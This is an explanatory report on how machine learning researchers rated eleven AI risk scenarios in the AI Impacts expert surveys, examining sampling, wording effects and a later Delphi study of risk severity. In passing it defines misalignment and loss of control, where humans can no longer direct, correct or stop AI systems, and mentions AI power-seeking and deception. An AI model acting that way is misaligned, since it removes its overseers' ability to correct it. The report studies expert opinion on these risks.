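# How machine learning researchers rate specific AI risk scenarios, and how their ratings compare with safety researchers' estimates

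## The surveys and the researchers who answered them

AI Impacts is a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, that studies the future of artificial intelligence. It runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes, for researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. There have been four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and AI Impacts released the results of the latest in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In every edition, respondents estimate when machines will outperform people and how good or bad the consequences will be for humanity. The 2023 and 2024 editions also list eleven AI scenarios, from deepfakes to engineered viruses, and ask whether each deserves "no", "a little", "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years.

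Much of the questionnaire depends on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a hypothetical milestone reached "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to think about what is feasible rather than what firms adopt, and to ignore tasks such as sitting on a jury, where being human is the qualification.

Four more terms name ways advanced AI could go wrong. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions all include a summary of this problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likens it to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but the owners of a misaligned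 system may notice the fault and switch it off first. Misuse means that people deliberately do harm with AI, for example by making a pathogen; the system then does what its user wants. Power concentration means that AI gives a ruler, a company or a small group lasting control over others. The categories overlap; for example, a dictator's use of AI to watch a population is both misuse and power concentration. Some scenarios on the AI Impacts list, such as people spending less time with one another, fit none of the four.

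### What each edition asked

The 2016 ESPAI introduced the core questions of the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents estimated when machines would take over all human work, judged the argument that AI could cause an explosive acceleration of technology, and gave their view of Russell's problem. They also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", where extinction was only an example of a very bad outcome.

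Six years later, AI Impacts reran the survey with almost the same questions. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists two added questions. One group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", an extinction-level outcome for short. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. This second question is the closest the survey comes to covering a specific risk, and it covers only one cause. The published questionnaire has no list of scenarios and no scale of concern. Researchers' ratings of misinformation, inequality and engineered viruses come from a different year's survey.

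The scenario results are easy to attribute to the wrong edition of the survey. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, which is fair for the core of the questionnaire but misleading for the scenarios. The 2023 results came out in January 2024 in a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A journal article with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2022 and 2023 editions side by side in October 2025. Its scenario results come only from 2023, as do its results on what traits AI systems will have in 2043, whether systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions, and what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic. The 2023 edition also added a third wording of the extinction question, with a time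 limit of a hundred years.

AI Impacts collected answers for the 2024 ESPAI in December 2024 and kept the scenario question, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. So the data were well over a year and a half old when they appeared.

| Edition | Venues | Responses | Response rate | Eleven scenarios | Extinction-level outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | somewhat above that of 2023 | no | only as an example of a very bad outcome |
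| 2022 (June to August) | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | no | two wordings |
| 2023 (October) | six venues | 2,778 | 15% | yes, 1,345 respondents | three wordings |
| 2024 (December) | six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | yes | three wordings |

### Who received an invitation

AI Impacts selects experts from the author lists of prominent venues rather than by reputation, and emails everyone whose address it can find. For the 2022 ESPAI, the organisers took everyone who published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, in 2021. They divided these researchers at random between their own survey and another team's, and contacted about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 replied, some only in part.

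For the 2023 survey, Grace and her co-organisers added those who had published at the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR, and wrote to around 20,000 researchers. This change of population could make comparisons between years unreliable, but 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

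They also paid respondents, after a pilot showed that payment raised participation. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace mentions sending $50 each to some 2,000 people in many countries, about $100,000 in all. Payment also affects who answers. It gives people with no interest in AI risk a reason to take part, and a survey like this would otherwise lose them.

In 2023, 95% of those who began the questionnaire finished it, compared with 73% in 2022. AI Impacts' defence of the surveys, that hardly anyone drops out, therefore holds for 2023 but is much weaker for 2022.

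For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses. They then removed 472 responses (23%) from people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Many of the people who didn't respond were probably also invited by mistake, so the true response rate among the intended researchers could be somewhat above or below the reported 10%. AI Impacts calls the 2024 ESPAI the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents to its own survey the year before.

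The respondents in all four editions had published technical papers. Grace and colleagues warn that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence the technology. This warning matters more for the scenario list than for the rest of the questionnaire. Machine learning researchers have some professional basis for guessing when a model will write a good history essay, but whether dictators will control their populations with AI, or automation will leave most people economically powerless, depends at least as much on politics and economics as on the technology.

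### Why only half the 2023 sample rated the scenarios

The scenario results come from 1,345 of the 2,778 people who took part, because the survey did not show everyone the question. To fit many questions into a short survey, the organisers randomly choose which question or variant each respondent sees at each stage. Most questions reach between 5% and 50% of the sample. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and that 90% answered the question people skipped most often.

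Because the 1,345 were chosen at random, they should resemble the other respondents, though the smaller sample makes the estimates slightly less precise. For a share near one half, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ±2.7 percentage points at the usual 95% level. The 2022 figures on extinction-level outcomes are much less precise. Only 149 people answered the general question that year and 162 the question about loss of control, so the corresponding margin is about eight points. The general question alone had 1,321 respondents in 2023.

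Assigning questions at random also let the organisers look for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. These effects can be very large. In 2023, some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The organisers have no firm explanation for the 69-year gap.

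People who have just estimated the chance of human extinction might give higher concern ratings to the scenarios that follow. The order of the questionnaire guards against this. Respondents who received the scenarios rated them before the question on long-run outcomes, which gave extinction as an example, and the direct question about extinction came at the end. The scenarios do include other catastrophes, such as a powerful system that causes disaster because its developers set its goals wrongly.

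### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The extinction figures of the 2023 ESPAI made headlines in January 2024 and drew a backlash, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A user named lilly argued, in a comment on Grace's Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), that many AI researchers are not much concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who did. Survey researchers call this participation bias or non-response bias. The objection is serious because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond.

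When questioned about response rates, AI Impacts usually cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and very large mailings could expect about 10%. It also notes that a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 got only 4%. All this may be true, but the argument, which lilly had already rejected, deserves little weight because answers can be skewed even when the response rate is normal.

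The evidence on how people came to take part is better. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could see at most three pages of the survey before having to answer a question, and only the third page mentions extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at questions left without answering any. Some recipients will have recognised Grace's name or the organisers' ties to the AI safety community, whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. But AI Impacts says that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates.

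Almost everyone who started the survey finished it. Grace considers a worst case for the extinction questions, in which the 5% who left early were the least worried respondents and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the last extinction question. If all of them had answered, the median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still a 5% chance. Unworried people quitting or skipping the question therefore can't explain the median, but this calculation doesn't account for people who never opened the email.

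The organisers had only public facts about the people who didn't respond, such as gender and place of study, so they compared response rates by group. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were about 10% of the researchers invited, so they should make up about 6.6% of the sample. Even if women and men differed by 20 points on a question, correcting the balance would change the overall result by less than one point. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others. Their lower response rate means the survey slightly understates researchers' concern about these outcomes.

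AI safety enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond, as Grace concedes. A handful of people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. To put an upper limit on their number, she uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", for which the questionnaire gave the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". She then looks only at respondents who had thought about the matter "a little" or "very little". Their median probability for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

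This is her best argument, but when many people give the same round number, opinions above and below it can shift considerably without changing the median. The journal article reports that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so interest and worry do go together in this sample. The check also concerns the extinction question, so it isn't direct evidence about the concern ratings.

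About 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 ESPAI responded, and 86% of them rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. Nonresponse bias could account for that majority only if fewer than 44% of those who didn't respond shared the view, about half the rate among respondents (0.15 × 86% + 0.85 × 44% ≈ 50%). No data on the nonrespondents' opinions exist to rule this out, but so large a gap between colleagues at the same conferences would be surprising.

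Too few researchers deliberately boycott the survey to produce it. Grace knows of a few who avoid the survey because of their views, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might account for 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts that figure. If it is right, they make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have chosen "no concern", and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the 86% falls to about 79%.

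People who took part because they care strongly about AI risk would presumably raise the ratings of scenarios in which powerful systems have the wrong goals. Those scenarios are already in the lower half of the list, so a sample with fewer such people would most likely rank them lower still and leave misinformation on top. The suspected bias therefore casts less doubt on the order of the ratings than on how high they are.

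The surveys' funders are another possible source of bias. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grant-makers that support work on AI risk, financed the research in the journal article. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 edition and planned to pay for it, until FTX went bankrupt. AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to put bias back in. Since AI Impacts is defending its own motives here, the public data are more reassuring. The organisers have posted the anonymised answers and the full questionnaire, and in December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI with open code, so outsiders can check the calculations. If the funders had any influence, it would more likely show in the choice of questions, which open data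 cannot correct.

Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 ESPAI think the survey probably under-represents staff of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, because those firms publish less and less at the six venues from which the survey draws its names. Comparing response rates by group cannot reveal this gap, since researchers who do not publish at those venues are never invited. It is also unclear in which direction the missing answers would shift the results, because those companies employ both people who are racing to build advanced AI and many of the people who study how it could go wrong.

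## The eleven scenarios and how they were rated

AI Impacts added the eleven scenarios to the 2023 ESPAI to cover a wider range of risks than earlier editions had. The organisers tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and they preregistered the survey and its analysis. Preregistration makes it harder to search for striking results afterwards, but it doesn't correct for an unbalanced list of scenarios. The choice and wording of the scenarios strongly affect the ranking.

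### The question and the scale

Respondents read a short description of each scenario and gave it a concern rating by choosing one of the four levels of concern for the next thirty years, through October 2053. The scale has no midpoint, so an undecided person had to choose either "a little" or "substantial". Reports of the results usually add the "substantial" and "extreme" shares together, so this choice determines whether an undecided person is counted in the total. If the combined share exceeds half, the median respondent chose at least "substantial".

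Respondents could also answer "I don't understand". Grace and colleagues excluded those answers, which numbered between 2 and 22 per scenario, or at most 1.6% of the 1,345 respondents. Excluding them makes almost no difference. Even if all 22 would have chosen "no concern" after a better explanation, a share of 73% would fall to just under 72%. The exclusion doesn't remove ratings from people who misread a description without noticing.

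The thirty-year limit matters most for scenarios that need far more capable machines than those of 2023. Two of the eleven begin with near-full automation of labour. The respondents' 50% date for HLMI falls within the thirty years, but they gave the automation of every occupation only a 10% chance by 2037, and their forecast did not reach 50% until the next century. Even then, people would lose their livelihoods only once firms adopted the machines. A researcher who expects mass automation in 2080 could therefore choose "a little" concern for the next thirty years and still find the prospect alarming. The limit matters less for deepfakes, which were already circulating when the survey went out.

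Respondents may also have read the time limit in two ways. Some may have counted only harm that happens by 2053. Others may have considered how much society should worry during those years, even about harm that comes later. The second reading would raise the ratings of long-term dangers, such as very powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

Respondents could also add a scenario under "other". Only 115 did, about 9% of the total, and 75% of them gave their addition substantial or extreme concern. In a blog summary of the results, AI Impacts reports that at least a third of participants gave this much concern to each of the eleven scenarios and to "other". For "other", this cannot mean a third of everyone who saw the question, because 75% of 115 is about 86 people, or 6% of the 1,345. The 75% doesn't belong in the ranking, where it would fall between opinion manipulation and engineered viruses,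 because people who write in a scenario have presumably picked one they care about.

Respondents made few additions, which is some evidence that the list covers most of what they had in mind. The evidence is weak because writing an answer takes more effort than ticking one, and people in the middle of a long questionnaire tend to skip it.

### The ratings

Grace and colleagues give the combined share of "substantial" and "extreme" answers for six of the eleven scenarios. They show each scenario's split among the four answers only in a bar chart, which orders the scenarios from most "extreme" answers to fewest. The table uses the same order.

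| Place by "extreme" answers | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" | Place by combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easy to spread | 86% | 1 |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 2 |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 3–4 |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality by favouring certain individuals | 71% | 5 |
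| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 3–4 |
| 6 | Biased AI systems make injustice worse, for example in hiring | 33–71% | 6–11 |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | 33–71% | 6–11 |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI systems and less with one another | 33–71% | 6–11 |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% | 7–11 |
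| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | 33–71% | 6–11 |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | 33–71% | 6–11 |

The ranges are inferred from the published figures. AI Impacts reports that every scenario had a share of at least a third, and the five without a published share cannot have exceeded the 71% for inequality, which ranked fifth.

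The preprint by Grace and colleagues narrows the ranges by reporting that six scenarios had combined shares above one half. Five of the six are false information, opinion manipulation, engineered viruses, authoritarian control and inequality. Economic powerlessness is at 47%, so the sixth must be one of the five scenarios with a range, and the other four lie between a third and a half. Biased AI is the most likely candidate because it comes next in the order of "extreme" answers, but that order is an unreliable guide to the combined shares.

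The two scenarios about misalignment, in which AI has the wrong goals, rank seventh and tenth by "extreme" answers. The tenth also describes a gradual loss of control. At least one of the two fell short of a majority of respondents, and both fell short if biased AI is the sixth scenario with a majority.

In the same survey, 54% of the machine learning researchers called Stuart Russell's version of the problem either "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field", and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, which is consistent with its low place on a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. The respondents also estimated the chance that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median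 answer was below an even chance. A researcher who doubts that AI systems will seek power has less reason to fear that systems with the wrong goals will acquire it.

Concern was broad as well as high, with the average respondent rating between six and seven of the eleven scenarios as "substantial" or above. This figure is the sum of the shares of respondents who gave each scenario such a rating. The five leading scenarios add 3.8 to the total, economic powerlessness adds almost 0.5, and the five scenarios whose shares are given as ranges add between 1.8 and 2.7.

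Respondents could express concern about so many scenarios because they rated each one separately, and could have rated all eleven "extreme". A high rating also did not commit them to supporting any remedy, and as a group they did not favor slower AI progress. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% a faster one. On a different question, 55% said that other people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

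### Two rank orders

Grace and colleagues rank the scenarios in two ways. In the article's text they use the combined share, which puts engineered viruses level with authoritarian control and two points ahead of inequality. In the chart they use "extreme" answers alone, which puts both authoritarian control and inequality above engineered viruses. Third place therefore differs between the text and the chart.

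The combined share is the "substantial" share plus the "extreme" share. The combined share for engineered viruses is about two points higher than for inequality, but the "extreme" share is no higher, so the "substantial" share must be at least about two points higher.

That is surprising because the scenario's example is an engineered virus, which could kill a great many people. Respondents may think such an attack is unlikely, or that inequality does more harm overall. A concern rating doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

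One could also award 0, 1, 2 and 3 points for the four answers and rank the scenarios by their average score. This average is the sum of three shares:

average score = share choosing at least "a little" + share choosing at least "substantial" + share choosing "extreme"

The article's text therefore ranks the scenarios by the middle term, while the chart ranks them by the last. An average uses more of the data, but it assumes that the steps from "a little" to "substantial" and from "substantial" to "extreme" are equal, which the words themselves don't support.

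Some comparisons don't depend on how the points are spaced. If one scenario leads another on all three shares, it has the higher average as long as a higher answer never earns fewer points. False information leads the whole list on two of the three shares, so its first place is fairly secure. The order of engineered viruses and inequality is much less secure, because it depends on how much more weight "extreme" gets than "substantial".

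The two orders have the same five scenarios at the top, with false information first and opinion manipulation second, so the disagreement between them is limited. The ratings indicate that machine learning researchers are more concerned about false information than about engineered viruses. They do not clearly show whether researchers are more concerned about engineered viruses or authoritarian control.

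### How large a gap has to be

Chance in the selection of respondents could also produce small differences between scenarios. For a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people, the margin of error at the 95% level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 73% who were concerned about authoritarian control, this gives

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,345) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4 percentage points. Under random sampling, the share among all the researchers whom the sample represents would probably lie between 70.6% and 75.4%. The 71% for inequality falls inside that interval, and it is tempting to conclude that the survey cannot tell the two scenarios apart.

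The calculation is only a rough guide to that question because it gives the uncertainty of a single share, and a comparison needs the uncertainty of the gap between two shares. If separate groups of 1,345 people had rated authoritarian control and inequality, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3.4 points, and a two-point lead would mean little. But the same people rated both scenarios, and researchers who worry about AI in general will tend to rate both highly. If the sample happens to include too many of these researchers, both shares rise together and the gap hardly changes.

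The margin on the gap therefore depends on the people who put the two scenarios on different sides of the line. Let *b* be the share who gave at least substantial concern to authoritarian control but not to inequality, and *c* the share who did the opposite. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

If 5% of respondents were concerned only about authoritarian control and 3% only about inequality, the margin of error would be 1.5 points, and the two-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the shares were 21% and 19%, the gap would be the same, but the margin would be 3.4 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. The gap is larger than the margin only if the two groups together make up less than about 14% of respondents. Readers can't work out the size of these groups from the combined shares alone, but they can count them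 in the anonymised answers that the organisers posted.

The larger gaps exceed their margins of error even when the comparison is least precise, which is the case if nobody was unconcerned about both scenarios in a pair. False information leads opinion manipulation by seven points, with a margin of at most about 3.1 points. Opinion manipulation leads engineered viruses and authoritarian control by six points, with a margin of at most about 3.7. The 47% for economic powerlessness has a margin of 2.7 points, so it falls narrowly short of a majority.

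These margins account only for random sampling error, not for any bias from researchers who didn't reply or from how the organisers described the scenarios.

### How the wording shapes the ranking

Four of the eleven descriptions include an example: deepfakes for false information, engineered viruses for powerful tools, discrimination in hiring for bias, and something the system might do for a catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals. An example makes an abstract danger easier to picture, which could raise its rating. It can also mislead people who quote the results. They may describe the 73% for dangerous groups as a rating of engineered viruses, but respondents rated powerful tools in general, and some may have had other weapons in mind.

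The 2023 ESPAI included one small test of whether an extra example changes people's answers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half read four examples of such research, and the other half also read a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ detectably (*p* = 0.56). This is mildly reassuring, but a fifth example in a list should matter less than the only example in a one-line description.

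A more serious problem is that some descriptions require much more to happen than others. For the top scenario to come true, AI only has to make false information easy to spread. It was already doing so in 2023, and the description requires no particular amount of harm. Inequality only has to get worse, by any amount. Dangerous groups have to make powerful tools but don't have to use them. The scenario about wrongly set goals requires a powerful system, a mistake in its goals and a resulting catastrophe. Economic powerlessness requires near-full automation and then the ruin of most people's bargaining position.

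Grace and colleagues suspect this kind of effect when they compare their 47% with opinion polls that found more concern about less drastic job losses. They suggest that people consider more extreme scenarios less likely. The same reasoning applies to their own list, which mixes mild versions of some risks with severe versions of others. If the list had instead contained "AI-generated falsehoods bring down a democracy" and "an AI system does something its developers did not intend", misinformation and misalignment might well have ranked in the opposite order. The ranking is therefore better evidence about the eleven descriptions than about the broad types of risk they represent.

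The ranking also depends on how many scenarios describe each risk. False information and opinion manipulation are similar, and they take the top two places. Since 86% were concerned about one and 79% about the other, at least 65% must have been concerned about both (86 + 79 − 100). People rated each scenario separately, so the second description did not draw concern away from the first, but it did push every other risk down a place. The list also has two scenarios about wrong goals and two about near-full automation, all in the lower half. If AI Impacts had merged each of these three pairs, the list would have eight entries, and authoritarian control would probably come second by "extreme" answers.

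Some descriptions also leave open who is to blame. "AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends" could refer to a government's propaganda campaign (misuse), a system that learns to steer opinion against its developers' wishes (misalignment), or recommendation algorithms that shift opinion as a side effect of holding people's attention. The 79% combines all these worries, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

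The two scenarios about wrong goals differ in a similar way. One ends in a catastrophe, and the other in a smaller human role in decisions. The second could be as bad if people can never get their role back, but its description doesn't mention permanence, so a respondent could easily picture managers leaving routine choices to software. This may help explain why it ranks tenth, three places below the catastrophe scenario.

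No scenario fully describes power concentration. The authoritarian scenario is about rulers who already have power and use AI to control their populations. No scenario describes a company, an army or a political faction that uses AI to seize power. The inequality scenario mentions gains for "certain individuals", but only economic gains. The economic powerlessness scenario describes the people who lose out but does not specify who, if anyone, ends up in charge. A researcher who feared an AI-assisted coup in a democracy would have had to write it in under "other" or express the fear through a scenario that only partly fits. The 73% for authoritarian control therefore does not measure concern about power concentration as a whole.

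### The date of the ratings

All these shares date from October 2023. Over the previous year, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, two open letters about the dangers of AI had drawn wide attention, and governments had begun to discuss regulation. Some of the concern may reflect those events. Researchers' opinions on related matters can also change quickly. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Shifts of that size could raise or lower concern about scenarios that depend on very capable machines.

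The 86% for false information and the 73% for authoritarian control come from a survey conducted fourteen months before the 2024 ESPAI. The 2024 survey kept the scenario question, so citations of these figures should include the year.

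## Whether concern means likelihood or severity

A researcher may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. AI Impacts asked only how much concern each scenario deserved, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate likelihood from severity. Researchers may therefore have rated false information as more concerning than misaligned systems because they expect it to do more damage, or because they think it is much more likely to happen, though far less damaging.

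The wording of the scenarios makes the comparison even harder. False information was already spreading easily in 2023, so a respondent who chose "a little" concern for it presumably thought the harm modest, while one who chose "a little" for the catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals probably thought it improbable. Comparing these ratings therefore partly means comparing an opinion about severity with an opinion about likelihood.

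### One respondent, three rankings

A hypothetical respondent might give AI misinformation a 95% chance over the next thirty years and expect modest harm, give an attack with an engineered virus a 20% chance and expect very serious harm, and give loss of control a 5% chance and expect enormous harm. The table puts invented numbers on these harms, in arbitrary units. Expected harm is the chance of a scenario multiplied by the harm it would do.

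| Scenario | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95% | 10 | 9.5 |
| Engineered virus | 20% | 400 | 80 |
| Loss of control | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

The respondent would rank misinformation first, the virus second and loss of control last by likelihood, and would reverse that order by severity. The order by expected harm would be the virus, loss of control, then misinformation. All three orders follow from the same beliefs, and the respondent could honestly give any of them when asked about concern.

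Misinformation is 19 times as likely as loss of control (0.95 / 0.05), so loss of control has the larger expected harm if it would be more than 19 times as bad. Someone would judge it far more than 19 times as bad if they pictured humanity permanently losing its say over its own future, but might judge it less bad than misinformation if they pictured a company losing control of its software for a week.

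A four-point scale hides much of this. Suppose the respondent rates by expected harm, choosing "substantial" for 5 or more units and "extreme" for 40 or more. Misinformation gets "substantial", while the virus, with an expected harm of 80, and loss of control, with 50, both get "extreme". If the respondent came to think loss of control a thousand times worse, its expected harm would rise to 50,000 and its rating would still be "extreme". All three scenarios count the same in the combined share.

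This can reverse the order of the risks for a whole group. Suppose nine of ten researchers put the expected harm of misinformation at 10 units and the tenth puts it at zero, while four put the expected harm of loss of control at 500 units and the other six put it at zero. The combined share is then 90% for misinformation and 40% for loss of control, but the average expected harm is 9 units for misinformation and 200 for loss of control. The combined share is a fair count of worried people but a poor guide to how much harm they expect.

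The anonymised answers to the 2023 ESPAI allow a partial check of whether concern reflects likelihood or severity, because respondents who rated the scenarios could also be asked the chance of an extinction-level outcome. If people who gave very low probabilities still rated the wrong-goals scenarios "extreme", they were probably rating severity. If the ratings rose steeply with the probabilities, likelihood mattered as well. The same check isn't possible for misinformation, because AI Impacts did not ask how likely it was or how much damage it would do.

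### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Two years after the 2023 survey, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts about likelihood and severity separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

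For each risk in their own field, the experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This method distinguishes between experts who might both have chosen "substantial concern" on the AI Impacts scale. For example, an expert who is sure of substantial harm puts all 100 points on that level, while one who expects either negligible or catastrophic harm might put 95 points on the first and 5 on the second.

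A risk could qualify as catastrophic in any of ten areas of harm. The threshold was more than a million deaths for physical harm and $100 billion for financial loss. Other areas had qualitative thresholds, such as a global collapse of democracy, a total surveillance state, or a breakdown of trust so complete that people can no longer tell what is true.

The experts answered once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their present practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short on purpose, because they feared that a specific spending figure would influence the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary audits and another binding international rules.

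The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals for business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
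| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or cyber-offence that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power. The range for false information in the last column is inferred. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, and false information was not among the five that stayed above 10%.

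The confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the order of the first four is uncertain. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, so the 12.8% for false information is less unusual than its place in the table suggests.

Misalignment is missing from the table, although its chance of catastrophe was about 17%. (Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic mitigations lowered it by eight points, to 9%.) That is higher than the figure for false information and about level with competitive dynamics. Misalignment drops out because the table selects risks by average severity, which gives catastrophes surprisingly little weight. To see why, take a risk with an even chance of substantial harm (level 3) or severe harm (level 4):

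0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5

Then take a risk with equal chances of minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm:

0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5

The two risks have the same average severity, but the first has no chance of catastrophe and the second has a 25% chance. A catastrophe scores only one point more than severe harm, however many people it kills. The five risks in the table differ by just 0.05 points in average severity but by almost nine percentage points in their chance of catastrophe. The probabilities are therefore more informative than the averages for anyone interested in disasters.

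Even these probabilities aren't enough to calculate expected harm, because the top severity level has no upper limit. An attack that kills two million people and the extinction of humanity are both catastrophic on this scale. Experts could therefore give two risks the same 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome while having enormously different amounts of harm in mind.

### What counted as a catastrophe

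A financial loss alone was enough to count toward the 12.8% for false information, so that figure is not the chance of mass death. Several experts' comments show that they had money in mind. One pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would reach the catastrophic level, even in a future that was going well overall. Another thought that no amount of spending could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years.

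A few experts with very high estimates can raise an average considerably. In the false-information category, 71 people claimed expertise. If nine of them had been certain that losses would pass $100 billion and the other 62 had seen no chance of catastrophe, the average would have been 12.7%, almost exactly the published figure. The real answers were surely more mixed, but readers can't tell from the average alone whether many experts were moderately worried or a few were certain.

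The category is also narrower than the AI Impacts scenario that topped the concern ranking, because it covers only AI systems that mislead people inadvertently. Deliberate propaganda falls under "disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale", and the loss of a shared view of reality falls under a third category. A researcher thinking of political deepfakes in 2023 would have found the closest match in the disinformation category, so the 12.8% chance of catastrophe does not correspond to the 86% concern rating.

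Adding up the five probabilities in the table, which sum to 90%, would also be wrong because the categories overlap. For example, a terrorist group that used a model's knowledge of biology to make a pathogen could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warned that the risks are not independent and should not be combined into an overall figure.

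### What the Delphi experts were concerned about

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the five years. This question is close to the one AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers, and the answers can be compared with the same panel's severity estimates.

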